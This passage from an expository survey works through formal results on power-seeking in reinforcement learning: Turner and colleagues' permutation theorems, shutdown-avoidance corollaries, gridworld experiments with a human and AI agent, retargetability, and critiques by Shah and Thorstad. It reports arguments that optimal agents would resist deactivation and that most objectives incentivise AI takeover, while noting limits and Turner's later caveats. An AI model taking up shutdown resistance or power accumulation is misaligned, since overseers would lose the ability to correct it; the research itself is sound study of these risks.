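Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run patterns, A and B, that the agent can bring about from its starting state. It has two conditions:

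1. A contains a copy of B.
2. The patterns in A and B share no states with the remaining non-dominated patterns.

Under these conditions, for most reward distributions, some pattern in A is at least as likely to be optimal for average reward as some pattern in B. The reverse claim fails if A has a non-dominated pattern outside the copy. The second condition serves the same purpose as the restriction on routes in Proposition 6.9: it ensures that the swap leaves the competitors unchanged.

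Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single 1-cycle. If the agent can reach at least two 1-cycles, then for most reward distributions, ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in a given one of them. If it can reach at least three, the reverse claim is false. The proof swaps the given state with one of the others, and the length of the routes to them doesn't matter.

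The cleaning robot qualifies because it can stay forever in Off, the kitchen or the study. With the original rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, the orbit has 60 members. For average reward, staying in Off is best in 20 of them, and staying in either the kitchen or the study is best in the other 40.

The same reasoning covers much larger environments in which an agent can be destroyed or shut down, and Turner and colleagues apply it informally to the video game Pac-Man. They expect Theorem 6.13 to be widely useful because reinforcement learning environments tend to be regular. For example, a robot that can move freely among three similar rooms has three matching sets of long-run patterns, one per room. Irregular randomness is an obstacle because it can leave two sets of patterns similar without either being an exact copy of the other.

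A robot could idle forever at one spot in the middle of a room, which makes that spot a 1-cycle. By Corollary 6.14, most reward functions do not favor staying there, but the robot may well cross the spot on its way elsewhere. An agent can't leave a terminal state, so if it means to end up elsewhere, it must avoid entering that state. This is how the corollary leads to a conclusion about shutdown, which is a terminal state.

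The corollary's guarantee also does not get stronger as the number of alternatives grows. In the robot's orbit, a room is best twice as often as Off, and with a thousand rooms and independent, identically distributed rewards, Off would almost never be best. Yet the corollary guarantees only that the alternatives do at least as well as Off in every orbit. Turner and colleagues ask whether an environment with a million suitable permutations has stronger incentives than one with a single permutation. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes later work that establishes lower bounds of this kind.

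Another gap is that results proved at γ = 1 may not hold at an ordinary discount rate such as 0.99. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left the corresponding question about the probability of being optimal to future work. The first version had shown that each reward function's optimal policies stop changing once γ is close enough to 1. The threshold depends on the reward function, and no single threshold below 1 works for all of them.

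"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" goes further than its theorems in places. It says that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them where physically possible, and it conjectures that at discount rates near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. It also says that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power, and that it is not yet clear when POWER-seeking disempowers others. Turner's dissertation predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. To derive that prediction from Theorem 6.13, someone would have to describe the world as a finite MDP and find the permutation the theorem requires.

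### The early correction

The first version of the theory was an attempt to link power and optimality more directly. It divided a state's POWER into contributions from the paths available in that state and related the size of each contribution to how likely the path was to be optimal. A commenter explained that, for uniform rewards, if one set of paths contributes 2K times as much POWER as another, it is at least K times as likely to be optimal.

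Rohin Shah, who later became a co-author, and Vanessa Kosoy noticed a problem with how Turner had interpreted this. A path's contribution is its value summed over only the reward functions that make it optimal, so calculating it requires already knowing which reward functions those are and how likely they are. Turner accepted the point in the December 2019 post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* and called the relationship "a bit tautological". The theorem could not support the claim that agents tend to head for the states with the most power, though no proof was known to be wrong.

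That claim is false. Shah suggested a counterexample in which a student can either go to college and then choose between two careers, or attend a trade school that leads to a third. Trade school graduates can still go to college afterwards, so trade school keeps all three careers open and gives the student more power. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, then two times out of three the best career requires college, and the student should go there directly because trade school would only delay them.

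An appendix to the 2021 paper describes another environment where the action that leads to more POWER is less likely to be optimal. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 but is optimal with probability only 1/3, while another leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. The appendix also proves that an action can lead to more POWER for most reward distributions without being more likely to be optimal for most of them. Turner and colleagues explain the difference by comparing POWER to a mean and optimality probability to a median. A state can have a high average value because it is very useful for a minority of goals, even if most goals are better served by going elsewhere.

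For a time, Turner still thought there was a good chance of proving a general theorem that agents tend to move from any given state toward states with more control over the future. A year later, *2019 Review Rewrite* (December 2020) reported that the relationship does not hold in general. Its explanation is related to the cleaning robot's 70 to 50 split. When most rewards are high and a few are very low, the route with more options can be less likely to be optimal, because a route that averages over several states behaves differently from one that depends on a single state. An example in the first version already showed a sign of this. Its two options are equally likely to be optimal under uniform rewards, but under a distribution that favors high rewards, one is optimal with probability (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20, or about 54% at γ = 0.5.

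Turner therefore stopped looking for a law that holds in every environment and instead looked for conditions on the environment that are sufficient for the conclusion. The permutations in the 2021 paper are such conditions. Both Proposition 6.9 and a fork between disjoint sets of long-run patterns guarantee that the action with more options tends to lead to more POWER and tends to be optimal. These results don't cover the detours, because there the two actions lead to overlapping options, as when the student can still choose college after trade school.

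In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post that presents the theorems. Turner wrote that the post is correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, because real policies are not optimal and reward functions are not goals.

### The theorem as a schema

With its blanks marked, the optimality result has this form:

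> In the environment **[1]**, the agent has two sets of options, **[2]** A and B. The permutation **[3]** turns every option in B into an option in A and leaves the set of competing options unchanged. Then at the discount rate **[4]**, every orbit of reward functions contains at least as many members that favor A over B as favor B over A.

The conclusion covers all rearrangements of the reward function, so the reward function is not a blank to fill in. The blanks depend on one another. If the discount rate is below 1, the options are visit distributions, and the permutation has to preserve their timing. If the discount rate is 1, the options are long-run patterns, and many more permutations qualify.

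| Blank | Eight-state environment | Cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | The eight states and their transitions, from the start | The five states and their transitions, from the start |
| 2. Option sets | A: the six visit distributions on the right; B: the four on the left | A: staying in the kitchen or the study; B: staying in Off |
| 3. Permutation | Swap each state on the left with its counterpart on the right | Swap Off and the kitchen |
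| 4. Discount rate | Any γ from 0 to 1 | Only γ = 1, meaning average reward |

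## 2021 to 2023: applying the optimal-policy theorems to environments

Besides their eight-state environment, Turner and colleagues discuss four cases that they do not write out as models: the video game Pac-Man, a room with a vase, three similar rooms, and choices between irreversible actions.

| Case | Blanks they fill | What they check | What they only make plausible | Grade of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
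| Pac-Man | The game's rules without its score; one game-over screen against everything else; average reward | The fatal move leads only to that screen | The agent can reach other permanent states with certainty | 2, close to 3 |
| Vase | A robot in a room; breaking the vase now or not | Nothing formally | A suitable permutation exists, and an intact vase adds a useful option | 2 |
| Three rooms | The permutation, which exchanges room numbers | Free and certain movement, by assumption | Real environments are this regular | 2 |
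| Fork | Two separate sets of long-run patterns; average reward | One set contains a copy of the other, by assumption | Such forks are common | 1 |

### Pac-Man

In Pac-Man, the player moves a character through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. Turner and colleagues keep the rules but remove the score, so that they can ask what other reward functions would favor. When a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game enters a terminal state showing the final configuration. Deaths in different places are therefore different states. They consider a moment when moving left means immediate death, and apply Corollary 6.14 for average reward:

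1. Moving left leads to one particular game-over screen. The agent stays there forever, so its average reward is simply the reward of that screen.
2. By moving in another direction, the agent can reach thousands of other long-run patterns. Some of these consist of staying forever in a single state, such as the screen for a later death elsewhere in the maze.
3. Swapping the immediate screen's reward with that of another permanent state pairs each reward function that favors dying now with one that does not.
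4. The agent can't leave the game-over screen, so a policy that ends up elsewhere must not move left.

This is a weaker kind of survival than it may seem. If the screen for a death in the top right corner has the highest reward, the optimal policy avoids the ghost on the left so that the agent can die in that corner. The corollary also covers only where the agent ends up, not whether it should go up or right or whether it will eat any pellets on the way.

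To complete the check, someone would have to describe a route that is certain to lead to another permanent state (or two such routes, for the strict version). This should be easy, because the ghosts move randomly only after Pac-Man eats a special pellet, when they can't kill him. A player who avoids the special pellets can therefore plan exactly where to die. Turner and colleagues don't write down such a route, so their argument falls just short of grade 3.

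### The vase

The vase example relies on Proposition 6.9, so the timing of the two branches has to match. The smallest environment that meets the proposition's conditions has three states: the robot in the doorway, in the room with the vase intact, and in the room with the vase broken. The robot can knock the vase over on its way in, or enter carefully and still be able to break it later. Swapping the "intact" and "broken" states turns knocking the vase over on entry into entering carefully and then leaving the vase alone, so the proposition applies.

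However, neither way of entering the room is optimal more often than the other. At any γ strictly between 0 and 1, a careful entry is better exactly when the intact room has the higher reward, which is true of half of the rearrangements of any three different rewards. Entering carefully and breaking the vase later is never strictly best, because it only mixes the two rewards. With uniform rewards, the intact room has more POWER (2/3 compared with 1/2), but this does not make a careful entry more likely to be optimal.

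In a larger room, the tie can disappear. Suppose the robot enters at one spot and can break the vase as it moves to another. Under some reward functions, it is then best to spend one step at the first spot with the vase intact and the rest of the time at the second with the vase broken. The robot can do this only if it enters carefully, so the strict version of the proposition holds.

Other details can make the proposition inapplicable, such as the robot being able to walk back to where it started. The permutation would then have to leave the starting state unchanged, because both branches begin there, but also swap it with the state where the robot is in the same spot but the vase is broken. Turner and colleagues don't specify these details, and whether a real room favors leaving the vase alone depends on them.

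### Rooms and forks

The three-room example shows how to look for a permutation. Turner and colleagues describe the robot's position by a room number and a place within the room. Swapping two room numbers turns every long-run pattern in one room into a pattern in the other. By Theorem 6.13, most reward functions don't favor staying in the third room over ending up elsewhere. If the robot can stand still anywhere, the rooms don't need to have the same shape, because standing still in the best spot is always optimal and only the number of spots matters. If each room has the same number of spots and every spot has a different reward, the best spot is in the third room for one third of the reward functions in each orbit.

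So far this has little to do with power, since the robot can always change rooms. If the third room's door locked behind the robot, the same count would imply that most reward functions favor staying out.

In a fork, two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns, and most reward functions favor the larger set. This description is more general, and Turner and colleagues do not name a particular case. In structuralist terms, it is an intermediate specialization, narrower than the theorem but still requiring the user to supply an environment. Turner and colleagues write that such forks "seem reasonably common" where actions are irreversible, but they do not survey environments to support this.

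Not every irreversible choice is a fork of this kind. Imagine a car on a one-way street with five parking places, the last of which is a scrapyard that it can't leave. At each of the other places, it can wait or drive on. For average reward and independent uniform rewards, the numbers are as follows:

| Parking place | Probability that driving on is optimal | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/5 | 5/6 |
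| 2 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 (scrapyard) | No choice | 1/2 |

At each of the first three places, driving on is usually optimal even though it reduces the car's POWER. A car that waits can still drive on later, so the two actions lead to overlapping sets and the fork result doesn't apply. Corollary 6.14 does apply, and it holds, since a car that starts at the first place ends up in the scrapyard for only one fifth of reward functions. Someone who read the corollary as a claim about each step would wrongly expect the car to stay where it is.

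### Randomness, near-symmetries and hidden information

The argument about Pac-Man depends on the game having little randomness. If one ghost always moved randomly, the agent could no longer reach any particular final screen with certainty, except by dying immediately, because every final screen includes the ghost's position. A permutation can turn a guaranteed outcome only into another guaranteed outcome, so the condition of Corollary 6.14 would fail.

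The conclusion itself can also become false. Consider a game with only five final screens, with rewards of 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 1 in some order. Moving left kills the agent immediately and leads to one of the screens. If the agent survives, it can choose between two gambles, each with an equal chance of leading to either of two further screens. Dying immediately is optimal in 64 of the 120 possible orders and surviving in only 56, although survival leads to more options and more screens. As in the cleaning robot's 70 to 50 split, avoiding the one bad state matters most.

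Smaller irregularities can also prevent the theorems from applying. If one action leads to a 50/50 gamble and every gamble after the other action is 51/49, no permutation can match them. When rewards are independent and evenly spread, such a small difference should usually have little effect on how often each action is optimal. A result with a wide margin would then probably still hold, but this would need its own proof. Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets of patterns to future work.

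They also leave out partial observability, where the agent sees only part of the state. Two rooms could have identical floor plans, but if one is dark, the robot may be unable to find the spot with the highest reward there. A permutation would have to match what the robot can see as well as where it can go.

### Computing POWER instead

When no suitable permutation exists, one can still try to calculate POWER directly. Turner and colleagues released code that does this for small environments without randomness, assuming independent uniform rewards. The code also calculates how likely each action is to be optimal. They used it on the environment in their appendix where the action leading to more POWER is less likely to be optimal.

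Exact calculation soon becomes impractical. A maze with 31 cells and five actions per cell (moving in four directions or staying put) has 5³¹ policies, or about 5 × 10²¹, although many are equivalent. The arcade version of Pac-Man starts each level with 244 pellets, so there are more than 10⁷³ possible sets of remaining pellets, even before counting the ghosts' positions. Turner acknowledged early on that calculating POWER formally is infeasible in nontrivial environments, and suggested combining the theorems with toy models and intuition.

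POWER can be estimated with less computation by drawing many reward functions at random, finding an optimal policy for each, and averaging the results. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) used this method in gridworlds, which are simple environments made of square cells. In a 31-cell maze, the agent's POWER was highest at junctions when γ was 0.01 and near the center when γ was 0.99.

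When γ is close to 0, only the next step matters to the short-sighted agent. Its POWER is then about n/(n + 1), the average of the highest of n uniform rewards, where n is the number of cells it can move to or stay in. A dead end has n = 2, a corridor 3 and a three-way junction 4, so POWER is about 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5.

These experiments use the POWER measure but none of the theorems, and the theorems would not have helped much. On a three-by-three grid, the center has more POWER than a corner, but Proposition 6.6 can't be used to prove it. The proof would require a permutation that turns every non-dominated route from the corner into a route from the center with the same timing. Together, those routes use every connection between neighboring cells, so the permutation would have to preserve them all. This is impossible because the corner has two neighbors and the center has four.

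### Two agents on a grid

A Markov decision process has only one decision-maker, so anyone else has to be modeled as part of the environment. The theorems permute the agent's rewards while leaving the environment unchanged, which is a poor description of people who would react differently to a robot with a different goal.

Harris and simonsdsuo avoid this problem by having the agents learn in turn. Agent H represents a human, and Agent A represents a powerful AI that learns much faster:

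1. They draw a reward function for each agent. Rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and independent across joint states, where a joint state specifies the positions of both agents.
2. Agent H learns an optimal policy while Agent A moves at random.
3. They freeze Agent H's policy, and Agent A learns the optimal response to it.
4. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and average the value that each agent obtains from each joint state.

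The original definition of POWER averages *optimal* values, but Agent H's POWER here does not, because Agent H can't adapt once Agent A has learned. Harris and simonsdsuo then calculate the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all joint states. A negative correlation means that positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

When the two agents always had identical rewards, the correlation was exactly 1. With independent rewards it was negative, at about −0.5 on the grid of three by three cells. There, the correlation between the agents' rewards had to reach about 0.2 before the correlation between their POWER rose to zero. In the maze, Harris and simonsdsuo used only independent rewards and varied whether the agents could occupy the same cell:

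| Discount rate of both agents | Sharing a cell allowed (961 joint states) | Sharing a cell forbidden (930 joint states) |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding the agents to share a cell reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because adjacent agents blocked each other's way and both lost POWER. In one pair of states, for example, Agent H stood in the same place while Agent A was either beside it in a corridor or at a junction. Agent H had more POWER with Agent A in the corridor when the agents could overlap (0.680 compared with 0.653), but less when they could not (0.640 compared with 0.651).

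For far-sighted agents, the same rule increased the conflict. Agent A had the most POWER in positions where it could trap Agent H in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9, which surprised Harris and simonsdsuo.

They call the negative correlation "instrumental misalignment-by-default", but part of the correlation comes from how they assign rewards. Because each joint state has its own reward, every move by Agent A changes the rewards that Agent H can reach, even when the agents can pass through each other. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own cell, and the agents could overlap, neither could affect the other and the correlation would be zero. The corridor trap is better evidence of conflict because Agent A physically restricts where Agent H can go.

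Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and they report only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. Their figures show how valuable positions are on average, which can differ from how often optimal agents move toward them, as the one-way street shows. The work also doesn't reach grade 4, because they derived no prediction from a theorem and observed only models they had built.

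### POWER in games

Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner supervised, gives a different definition for several agents. It uses Bayesian games, in which each player privately learns its own goal and all players then act at once. A player's POWER is the highest expected reward it could get by choosing its action while the others keep their current strategies, averaged over the goals it might have.

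Stavrianos proves that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, the players' POWER sums to at least c. The sum equals c exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

Matching pennies is a simple example. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point to the second if they don't, so c = 0. If both always show heads, the first player already wins and has a POWER of 1. The second could win by switching to tails, so its POWER is also 1, and the total is 2. If both choose at random with equal probability, neither can expect more than 0 whatever it does, and the total falls to 0.

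Stavrianos uses "power-scarcity" for the general idea that as players get better, they leave fewer mistakes for others to exploit, and one player's gain in POWER tends to be another's loss. The theorem supports this only for games of pure conflict. Oddly, the theorem also implies that total POWER can be highest when everyone plays badly, because POWER counts what each player could win separately, even if they couldn't all win together.

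Games in which all players have the same rewards are the other extreme. A June 2021 follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats the two extremes as limiting cases and hypothesizes a general relationship between how well the players' goals agree and how scarce POWER is.

This work uses the idea of POWER but not the permutation theorems. Its games last a single move, so a player has no later options to keep open and no shutdown to avoid. Stavrianos planned to extend it to games with many moves. Turner later added a warning to Stavrianos's post, again because reward functions are not goals.

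## 2022: retargetability in place of optimality

The 2021 theorems describe an agent that always finds the best policy for its reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces this assumption with a much weaker one. The swapping proof needs the agent's choice to move from one outcome to the other when the two outcomes trade values. Optimal agents meet this condition, and so do many agents that are far from optimal. In a post about the paper with the same title, Turner calls the focus on optimal policies a "red herring" for alignment and says that the newer paper has a better chance of applying to realistic agents.

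### Procedures, parameters and outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli explain the idea with a simplified version of Pac-Man that can end in only three ways. A ghost catches the agent immediately, or the agent survives and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. Let A be the set containing only the ghost, and B the set containing the two fruits. (In the 2021 theorems as described above, A was the larger set. Here it is the smaller one.)

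A decision procedure takes a parameter θ and returns two probabilities, p(A | θ) and p(B | θ). The parameter is usually a utility function but can be any adjustable setting. A parameter *favors* B if p(B | θ) is greater than p(A | θ). Its orbit is the set of all its rearrangements, as before. Outcomes can be states, whole histories or physical objects, so the setup no longer requires a Markov decision process.

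A procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter that favors A into one that favors B. A utility maximizer is simply retargetable because if it chooses the ghost, the ghost has the highest utility, so swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's makes it choose the cherry.

Three other procedures show how much the definition lets in and what it leaves out:

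- **Random choice.** The agent ignores the parameter and picks one of the three outcomes at random. It survives with probability 2/3 whatever the parameter is. No parameter favors A, so there is nothing to retarget and the definition holds trivially.
- **A numbered dial.** The parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6. The agent chooses the ghost if the number is 1 and a fruit otherwise. Exchanging 1 with any other number changes the choice from the ghost to a fruit.
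- **Stubborn choice.** The agent always chooses the ghost. Every parameter favors A, and no permutation can change that, so the procedure is not retargetable.

The stubborn agent matters because a machine that always switches itself off on request, whatever its other goals, is stubborn in the same sense. The theorem does not apply to such a machine.

### Retargeting in several ways at once

There are two fruits, so there are two ways to redirect a maximizer away from the ghost. To count such ways, Turner and Tadepalli define *n-fold retargetability*. For every orbit, there must be n permutations that meet three conditions whenever they act on a parameter in the orbit that favors A:

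1. Each permutation turns the parameter into one that favors B.
2. Each new parameter belongs to Θ, the set of parameters under consideration.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same new parameter, even if they start from different ones.

The second condition matters when Θ leaves out some rearrangements. If designers only use utility functions that rank the ghost highest, swapping the ghost's utility with a fruit's gives a utility function outside Θ, and every parameter in Θ favors the ghost.

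The third condition prevents double counting. Turner and Tadepalli construct a procedure whose parameter is an ordering of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The procedure favors the ghost for 1-3-2, 2-1-3 and 3-2-1, and fruit for the other three orderings. Exchanging any two numbers changes which one it favors, so each ordering that favors the ghost can be redirected to fruit by exchanging its first and second numbers or its first and third. But these six exchanges produce only three distinct orderings, each of them twice, so the orbit splits evenly even though both exchanges always work.

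### Theorem 3.6 and its proof

According to Theorem 3.6, if a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit at least n times as many parameters favor B as favor A. The proof is a short count:

1. Take any orbit, and let a be the number of its parameters that favor A.
2. Apply the first permutation to each of them. By conditions 1 and 2, this gives parameters in Θ that favor B. They belong to the same orbit because they are still rearrangements of the original parameter.
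3. A permutation never turns two different parameters into the same one, so step 2 gives exactly a different parameters.
4. Do the same with the remaining permutations, which gives n groups of a parameters each.
5. By condition 3, no parameter belongs to two groups. The orbit therefore contains at least n × a parameters that favor B.

With n = 1, this is the 2021 sense of "most", and larger values of n give a stronger guarantee. At least n × a parameters in the orbit favor B, so those that favor A make up at most 1/(n + 1) of the parameters that favor either side. Including ties in the total cannot raise that share, so at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit either favors B or is tied.

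This answers the question Turner and colleagues left open in 2021: whether more permutations mean stronger incentives. Turner and Tadepalli prove a version of the earlier results on average reward with n permutations in place of one. In the eight-state environment, the agent can stay forever in the terminal state or in any of three others, so at least three quarters of the reward functions in each orbit make it optimal to avoid the terminal state. For the cleaning robot, which can stay in Off, the kitchen or the study, the guarantee rises from one half to two thirds, which matches the 40 out of 60 reward functions counted earlier. With a thousand rooms, the guarantee would be 1,000/1,001.

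The method counts only whole copies. If A has two outcomes and B has three, B has room for only one copy of A, and the guarantee drops to one half. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that for optimal choice the ratio should be 3 to 2, which would raise the guarantee to three fifths.

### Three outcomes in six orders

Turner and Tadepalli assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in all six possible orders, and work through each order for four decision rules. A maximizer picks the outcome with the highest utility, and a minimizer picks the one with the lowest. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each outcome with probability proportional to e^(utility/T), where the temperature T controls how random the choice is. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes whose utility reaches a threshold, here 3.

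The last four columns give the probability that the agent chooses a fruit and so survives:

| Cherry, apple, ghost | Maximizer | Minimizer | Boltzmann (T = 1) | Satisficer (threshold 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
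| **Orders favoring fruit / ghost / neither** | **4 / 2 / 0** | **4 / 2 / 0** | **4 / 2 / 0** | **2 / 0 / 4** |

The maximizer dies when the ghost is worth 10, and the minimizer dies when it is worth 0. The ghost has each of these values in two of the six orders, and a fruit has it in the other four.

The satisficer accepts the outcomes worth 10 and 5 and rejects the one worth 0. In the two orders where the ghost is worth 0, only the fruits remain and the agent certainly survives. In the other four, the ghost and one fruit are both acceptable, so the agent survives half the time and neither survival nor death is favored. Turner and Tadepalli's caption puts the share of orders that strictly favor survival at two thirds for all four rules, but their numbers give one third for the satisficer.

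The theorem still holds, because no order favors the ghost, and two is at least twice zero. But as the example shows, the bound of n/(n + 1) covers ties as well as strict preferences, and it guarantees nothing about the strict share alone. With a threshold of 11, the satisficer finds no outcome acceptable, so both probabilities are zero by definition and all six orders are ties.

### Rules that depend only on expected utility

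Theorem A.13 covers a large class of decision rules at once, which avoids the tedium of checking the three conditions for each new rule. An *outcome lottery* is an option that leads to various outcomes with given probabilities. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule *EU-determined* if its choice depends only on the number of available lotteries and their expected utilities.

Let C be the set of all available lotteries, with A and B as parts of it. B *contains n copies* of A if there are n permutations of the outcomes with the following properties:

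- Each permutation exchanges outcomes in pairs or leaves them where they are, and it turns A into a set of lotteries inside B. Call these sets B₁, B₂ and so on.
- The permutation that turns A into one copy leaves every other copy unchanged as a set.

Theorem A.13 also requires each permutation to leave C unchanged as a set. If these conditions hold and the procedure is EU-determined, every orbit of utility functions has at least n times as many members that favor B as favor A. In the Pac-Man example, swapping the ghost with the cherry gives one copy and swapping it with the apple gives another, so n = 2.

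The proof adapts the earlier swapping argument. Suppose that a utility function u favors A, and let u₁ be the result of exchanging utilities so that B₁ takes the place of A. Under u₁, the lotteries in B₁ have the expected utilities that those in A had under u, and the reverse. An EU-determined procedure must therefore exchange their probabilities too. B is also at least as likely as B₁, which is only a part of it. Together these facts give

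p(A | u₁) = p(B₁ | u) ≤ p(B | u) < p(A | u) = p(B₁ | u₁) ≤ p(B | u₁),

so u₁ favors B. This establishes the first condition of n-fold retargetability. The second holds because Θ contains every utility function.

For the third condition, suppose that u and another utility function v both favor A, and that exchanging A with B₁ in u gives the same function w as exchanging A with B₂ in v. Then B₂ is as likely under w as A is under v. B₂ is also as likely under w as under u, because the exchange with B₁ leaves B₂ alone. Since u favors A, B₂ is less likely than A under u, so A is less likely under v than under u. Swapping the roles of u and v in this argument shows that A is also less likely under u than under v, which is a contradiction.

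Turner and Tadepalli list three more rules besides the four in the table. One is to choose at random among the options tied for best. Another is to draw k options at random and take the best. The last is quantilization, in which the agent ranks the options by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. They prove their result for quantilization only when the quantilizer starts from a uniform distribution over the options.

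The uniform starting point matters. Suppose a quantilizer starts from a distribution that puts 90% of its weight on the ghost and 5% on each fruit, and picks from the top half. Even when the ghost is worth 0, the two fruits fill only a fifth of the top half, and the ghost fills the rest. All six orders then favor the ghost. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their conclusion extends to starting distributions that give every option in B at least as much weight as any option in A. This example doesn't meet that condition, because the ghost has more weight than either fruit.

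Many odder rules are also EU-determined. An agent that picks the outcome with utility closest to 5 dies in two of the six orders, just like the maximizer. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to maximize or satisfice is also EU-determined, because it still responds only to expected utilities. A rule escapes the theorem only if it treats an option differently because of what it is, as the stubborn agent does with the ghost. One commenter on Turner's post suggested that agents that accept correction may therefore have to care about means as well as ends.

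### What the generality costs

If maximizers and minimizers reach the same result, the tendency has little to do with how well an agent pursues its goals. The minimizer alone would be weak evidence for this, because minimizing a utility function is the same as maximizing its negative, and a minimizer can be just as skilled as a maximizer. Agents that barely respond to utility make the point more clearly. With the same utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the six orders divide as follows:

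| Rule | Setting | Favor fruit | Favor ghost | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | T = 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| | T = 20 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of k random draws | k = 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| | k = 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Satisficer | Threshold 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| | Threshold 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| | Threshold 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantilizer | q = 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| | q = 2/3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| | q = 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Under every rule, the count is most lopsided at the least selective setting. For example, when T is above about 10.4, the Boltzmann agent chooses so randomly that it is more likely to pick one of the two fruits than a ghost worth 10. A completely random chooser favors survival in every order because two of the three outcomes involve surviving.

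All these rules assume that the agent is already skilled enough to bring about whichever outcome it selects. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this by contrasting driving to a random destination with turning the steering wheel at random. Suppose that each fruit lies ten forks away and every wrong turn leads to a ghost. An agent that picks a fruit at random and knows the way will reach it. An agent that tosses a coin at every fork has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a given fruit. Its utility function doesn't affect where it ends up, so it isn't retargetable. The theorem therefore applies only to how an agent chooses among outcomes after it has learned to reach them, and for a trained agent that learning is often the harder part.

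Theorem 3.6 does not require B to be larger than A. The numbered dial chooses a fruit at five of its six settings because of its design, and would do so even if there were a hundred kinds of ghost. A dial that chose a fruit only at setting 1 would be five-fold retargetable *toward* the ghost. The number of outcomes starts to matter only in Theorem A.13, where the procedure depends only on each option's expected utility.

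That makes the result depend on how someone lists the outcomes. Suppose the game had five different death screens, all of which the agent could reach, and still only two fruits. The set of deaths would then contain two copies of the set of fruits, and every EU-determined procedure would favor death or be tied in at least two thirds of each orbit. For a maximizer that assigns a different utility to each of the seven outcomes, the exact share would be 5/7.

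In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) turns this into an objection to the 2021 version of the theorem, but expects many of the same points to hold for its successors. In the eight-state environment, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there.

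Thorstad sees two possible replies. The first is to accept the conclusion, but then there is an easy way to make most agents harmless, so the threat was not a lasting one. The second is that a sophisticated agent would see the states of Dreamland as much the same and value them similarly, but this gives up the way of counting that made shutdown look unlikely. The theorem is still correct, even about Dreamland, but a count of outcomes is informative only if there is some reason to divide them up that way, and the theorem cannot provide one.

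The step from larger option sets to power is also informal. POWER, the 2021 measure of average optimal value, does not appear in Theorem A.13. Turner and Tadepalli reason that an agent generally has to stay alive or gain control to reach the larger set, so choosing from that set counts as seeking power. Thorstad therefore groups their result with theorems about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, rather than with theorems about acquiring power. A separate dispute is whether the share of an orbit bears on how likely a real agent is to behave in a certain way.

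Comparisons between procedures' outcomes can also run in a circle once probabilities lie between 0 and 1. A commenter on Turner's post gave an example with three options and three parameter settings that form a single orbit. Scaled to probabilities, it looks like this:

| Option | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Y | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| Z | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |

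X is more likely than Y in two of the three settings, Y is more likely than Z in two, and Z is more likely than X in two, so it makes no sense to conclude that the procedure tends toward any of them. The commenter proposed adding up each option's probabilities across the orbit instead of counting settings. Each option's total is 1, so the three are tied. Comparing totals can't produce a cycle, but it requires a stronger form of retargetability, in which a permutation that moves the choice from A to B must also give B at least as large a lead as A had before.

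Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the assumptions about how the agent chooses, but they left the requirements on the environment almost unchanged. B must still contain exact copies of A. At γ = 0.5, the cleaning robot's rooms still provide no copy of Off, so Theorem A.13 implies nothing about whether the robot switches itself off.

### The schema with new blanks

With its blanks marked, Theorem 3.6 has this form:

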